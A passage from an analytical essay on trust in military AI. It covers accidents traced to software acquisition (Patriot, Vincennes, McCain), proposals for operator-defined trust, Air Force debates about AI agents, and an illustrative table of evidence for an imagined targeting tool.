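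Other doubts need a different response. Some participants preferred a human pilot even to a much more accurate drone. Many of them probably knew what they were rejecting, so a government would have to change the weapon's limits or defend those limits in the legislature. After the school strike in Minab, members of Congress asked for facts that the Pentagon had or could obtain, which a campaign about the benefits of Maven would not have provided.

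Honest communication will sometimes reduce trust. The British ethics panel advised explaining the limitations of AI products as well as their benefits, which could make people justifiably more doubtful about a weak product. Their doubt would give the ministry a reason to improve or withdraw the product.

### Accidents that begin in acquisition

Hawley traced the Patriot shootdowns to decisions that others had made years earlier. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding turns that idea into a general theory. He argues that software often contributes to military accidents because its designers make the important choices before operators can correct them.

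Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development. A contractor and the military agree on requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the software in that order. Operators give most of their feedback near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Accidents can follow in three ways:

- The controls or displays confuse people under stress.
- Developers miss a danger because they don't know how soldiers will use the system.
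- Testers or operators find a fault, but it is too late or too expensive to fix.

Ding's example of the problem is a 1991 missile attack. A timing error made the Patriot system less precise the longer it ran, and a battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

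Two older theories explain accidents differently. Normal accidents theory holds that failures are inevitable in systems so complex and closely connected that small faults spread quickly. Research on high reliability organisations suggests that experienced staff who learn from their mistakes can run dangerous technology safely. Ding thinks both are useful but begin too late, after the military has fielded the software. He tests his own theory on three accidents and one success.

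| Case | Evidence for Ding's theory | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | An engineer had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but Aegis did not have one. The Navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours. | Stress, inexperience and a possible mix-up of aircraft track numbers |
| Patriot, 2003 | Exercises had revealed the identification faults, but nobody fixed them. | Short training, and false tracks that were hard to foresee |
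| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Developers put steering and thrust on touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment. Ten sailors died in a collision. | Exhaustion and poor training |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The Air Force's software unit, Kessel Run, had developed a flight-planning tool in short cycles with its users. It fixed an outage within 12 hours. | A single mission, with less danger from a software error |

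The *McCain* is the strongest case. American transport safety investigators concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, and crews the Navy surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Kabul case is weaker because, although the airlift moved more than 120,000 people, a planning tool that fails under load is much less dangerous than a radar that mislabels aircraft.

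Ding's cases show how acquisition can cause accidents, but not how often it does. The waterfall method was typical of military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never caused a serious accident. Comparing accident rates under different methods would provide better evidence, and Ding thinks this may become possible as systems such as Aegis move to continuous updates.

Ding's research also matters for democratic legitimacy, because an inquiry that examines only the crew gives legislators an incomplete explanation. The official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Ding observes that military officers usually staff such inquiries and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Legislators who read a report like this could punish an officer without fixing the faulty contract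 process.

Hegseth's strategy adopts part of Ding's remedy by calling for operators' feedback "within days not years" and rapid updates. The Pentagon also introduced procedures for AI-assisted software development on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Faster cycles could fix a confusing screen in a week instead of a decade. But a hurried update can introduce a new fault, so regular testing matters more when cycles are shorter.

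### Whether operators should define trust

If operators' views come too late in acquisition, one solution is to give operators the decisive say. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues for this. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official who works for ARI, compares three groups that could define trustworthy AI:

- Engineers would emphasise security and laboratory tests, and might produce systems that are "elegant, secure… and brittle".
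- Lawyers and political appointees would emphasise explanations and human approval, mostly so that someone could take the blame.
- Operators would want equipment that is reliable, easy to use and tough enough for battle.

He proposes requiring every AI system to pass through an "operator trust" assessment before production or deployment. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would resolve conflicts between definitions and could hold back a program that operators did not trust.

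The proposal has merits. Operators know about dust, bad radio links and tired crews, and Ding's cases show what can happen when developers learn about these conditions too late. Plummer also suggests good questions for a trial. Does the system work with poor communications? Does it reduce mental effort? Can people connect it to their other equipment without an engineering degree? Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically?

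He is less convincing when he writes that under the operators' definition, trustworthiness is "measured by adoption and diffusion". A program could spread quickly because it is pleasant to use, and none of his questions tests whether operators notice its errors.

Operators also cannot judge rare failures from experience. Suppose a targeting program makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases and a unit tries it on 2,000. There is an 82 percent chance that no such mistake occurs in the trial. If the armed forces then use the program on 1,000 cases a day, they should expect one such mistake every ten days on average. Even if a mistake did occur in the trial, the unit might not recognise it, because analysts often don't learn whether a target was what the software said it was. Engineers can search for these failures by testing unusual cases with known answers.

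Soldiers also cannot consent on the public's behalf. Officers and voters may weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives differently. Plummer would have Congress create the operator assessment, but he does not include citizens among the groups whose definitions of trust he considers.

Plummer calls the other definitions "enabling" and says that officials should weigh operators' views against security and operational tests. That is hard to reconcile with making operators' trust the "decisive standard". A more defensible rule would let operators block a system that they cannot use safely, without letting their approval override a failed test or a legal limit. Clark and McLemore's version is also easier to defend, because they would have operators trained in how AI works certify systems based on exhaustive tests.

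### The Air Force debate about agents

The US Air Force faced a harder version of this problem in 2026 as it prepared to use AI agents. An agent is a model with tools, memory and the ability to plan, so it can carry out tasks that take many steps. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for a move from "deliberate experimentation" to using AI across the organisation.

Senior figures have sent airmen different messages about AI. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating cadets not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). The title of a July article, *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026), suggests that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall favored relying on AI. The two views can be compatible, since a pilot could let software fly an aircraft and still choose its targets. *Trust between operators,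 CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall also expects simulations and exercises to build operators' trust in the uncrewed jets that will fly alongside them.

Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, said that AI systems were becoming more powerful but harder to explain. MeriTalk reported that he wanted to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management rather than technical transparency alone. Risk management can make a system safer to depend on, but leadership and culture can also make airmen trust a system that has not improved, as the Army's culture did with Patriot.

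Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, has suggested starting with narrow uses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* explains that operators would then have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and could second-guess the system. This is a good way to calibrate operators' reliance, but the most useful agents will do long tasks that are hard to check. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 30-step task without error only 74 percent of the time. An airman who has watched it perform single steps would probably expect a higher success rate.

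Air defence crews may have no time to check a system's output. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, speaking at a conference in September, described airmen with seconds to stop a mass of drones. Hiatt wants humans in the loop at first and eventually outside it. Epirus has a commercial interest in this, but defence against drones is one of the better cases for automation. Hiatt spoke mainly of airmen's confidence that a directed-energy weapon would bring a drone down. The Patriot crews' missiles also worked, but the target was misidentified, so airmen need evidence about the reliability of target identification too.

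Nichols goes furthest, proposing that commanders treat agents as subordinates. Commanders would qualify the agents on real missions, give them a clear intent, and watch how they perform when cut off from their headquarters. He accepts that an agent, unlike a soldier, cannot answer for its actions, so the commander has to take responsibility for every risk. His experience with dozens of agents comes from a hobby in which they search for cheap computer hardware and mistakes do little harm.

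Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a poor goal for that training because an airman who has learned where an agent fails may be less comfortable with it but use it better. Permissions also concern citizens. Clark and McLemore would let a commander "unrestrain" automated defences in a crisis, accepting a higher risk of friendly fire in exchange for speed, and restrain them again afterwards. Legislators could decide in advance which systems a commander may unrestrain and require a report each time.

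### Evidence for an imagined targeting tool

Suppose a ministry buys a program to find rocket launchers in drone video. Analysts review each label before a commander considers a strike. The table uses invented figures to show evidence that would help operators and the public judge the program.

| Subject | Evidence for operators | Evidence for the public | What neither can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
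| Accuracy | In tests, 20 of 1,000 labels were wrong in clear air and 50 of 200 in dust | An independent laboratory repeated the tests and published the overall result | A published average won't help an analyst in a dust storm, and the ministry's own figures don't amount to an outside check |
| Human review | In exercises, analysts caught 32 of 40 planted mistakes and wrongly rejected 12 of 200 correct labels | A yearly report gives the share of planted mistakes that analysts caught | Practice doesn't show the public that review works, and a report doesn't give analysts practice |
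| Permitted use | The screen shows the age of the intelligence and warns if the target is outside the program's tested uses | The legislature authorised the program to find launchers, but not to rank people | A warning on a screen gives no authority, and a law can't reveal that a map is out of date |
| Mistakes in service | Analysts learn about each confirmed mistake within a day | The minister must explain any strike that killed civilians within 60 days | A technical alert doesn't hold anyone responsible, and a minister's statement comes too late for the next shift |
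| Updates | Each unit repeats its tests before using a new version | The legislature votes again if the program gains a new purpose | Passing a test doesn't authorise a new purpose, and a vote doesn't show that the new version works |

A unit can use the operators' figures straight away to decide whether to use the program in dust. If the program labeled 900 objects in clear air and 100 in dust each month, it would make about 18 mistakes in clear air and 25 in dust. If analysts catch 80 percent, as they did in the exercises, about nine of the 43 mistakes get through. If the unit stops using the program in dust, only about four of the program's mistakes get through, although analysts will make some of their own on the dusty images.

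These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 40 planted mistakes. The analysts' true success rate could plausibly be from 65 to 90 percent, so between four and 15 mistakes might get through if the unit kept using the program in dust. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones. More exercises would narrow the range, and the independent laboratory could check whether the planted mistakes were realistic.

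Exercises cannot settle how many mistakes are acceptable. A legislature might tolerate four a month while the launchers are firing on a city, but not once a ceasefire has begun. To decide, it would need to know how many mistakes get through with the program, and the ministry's estimate of how many launchers analysts would miss without it.
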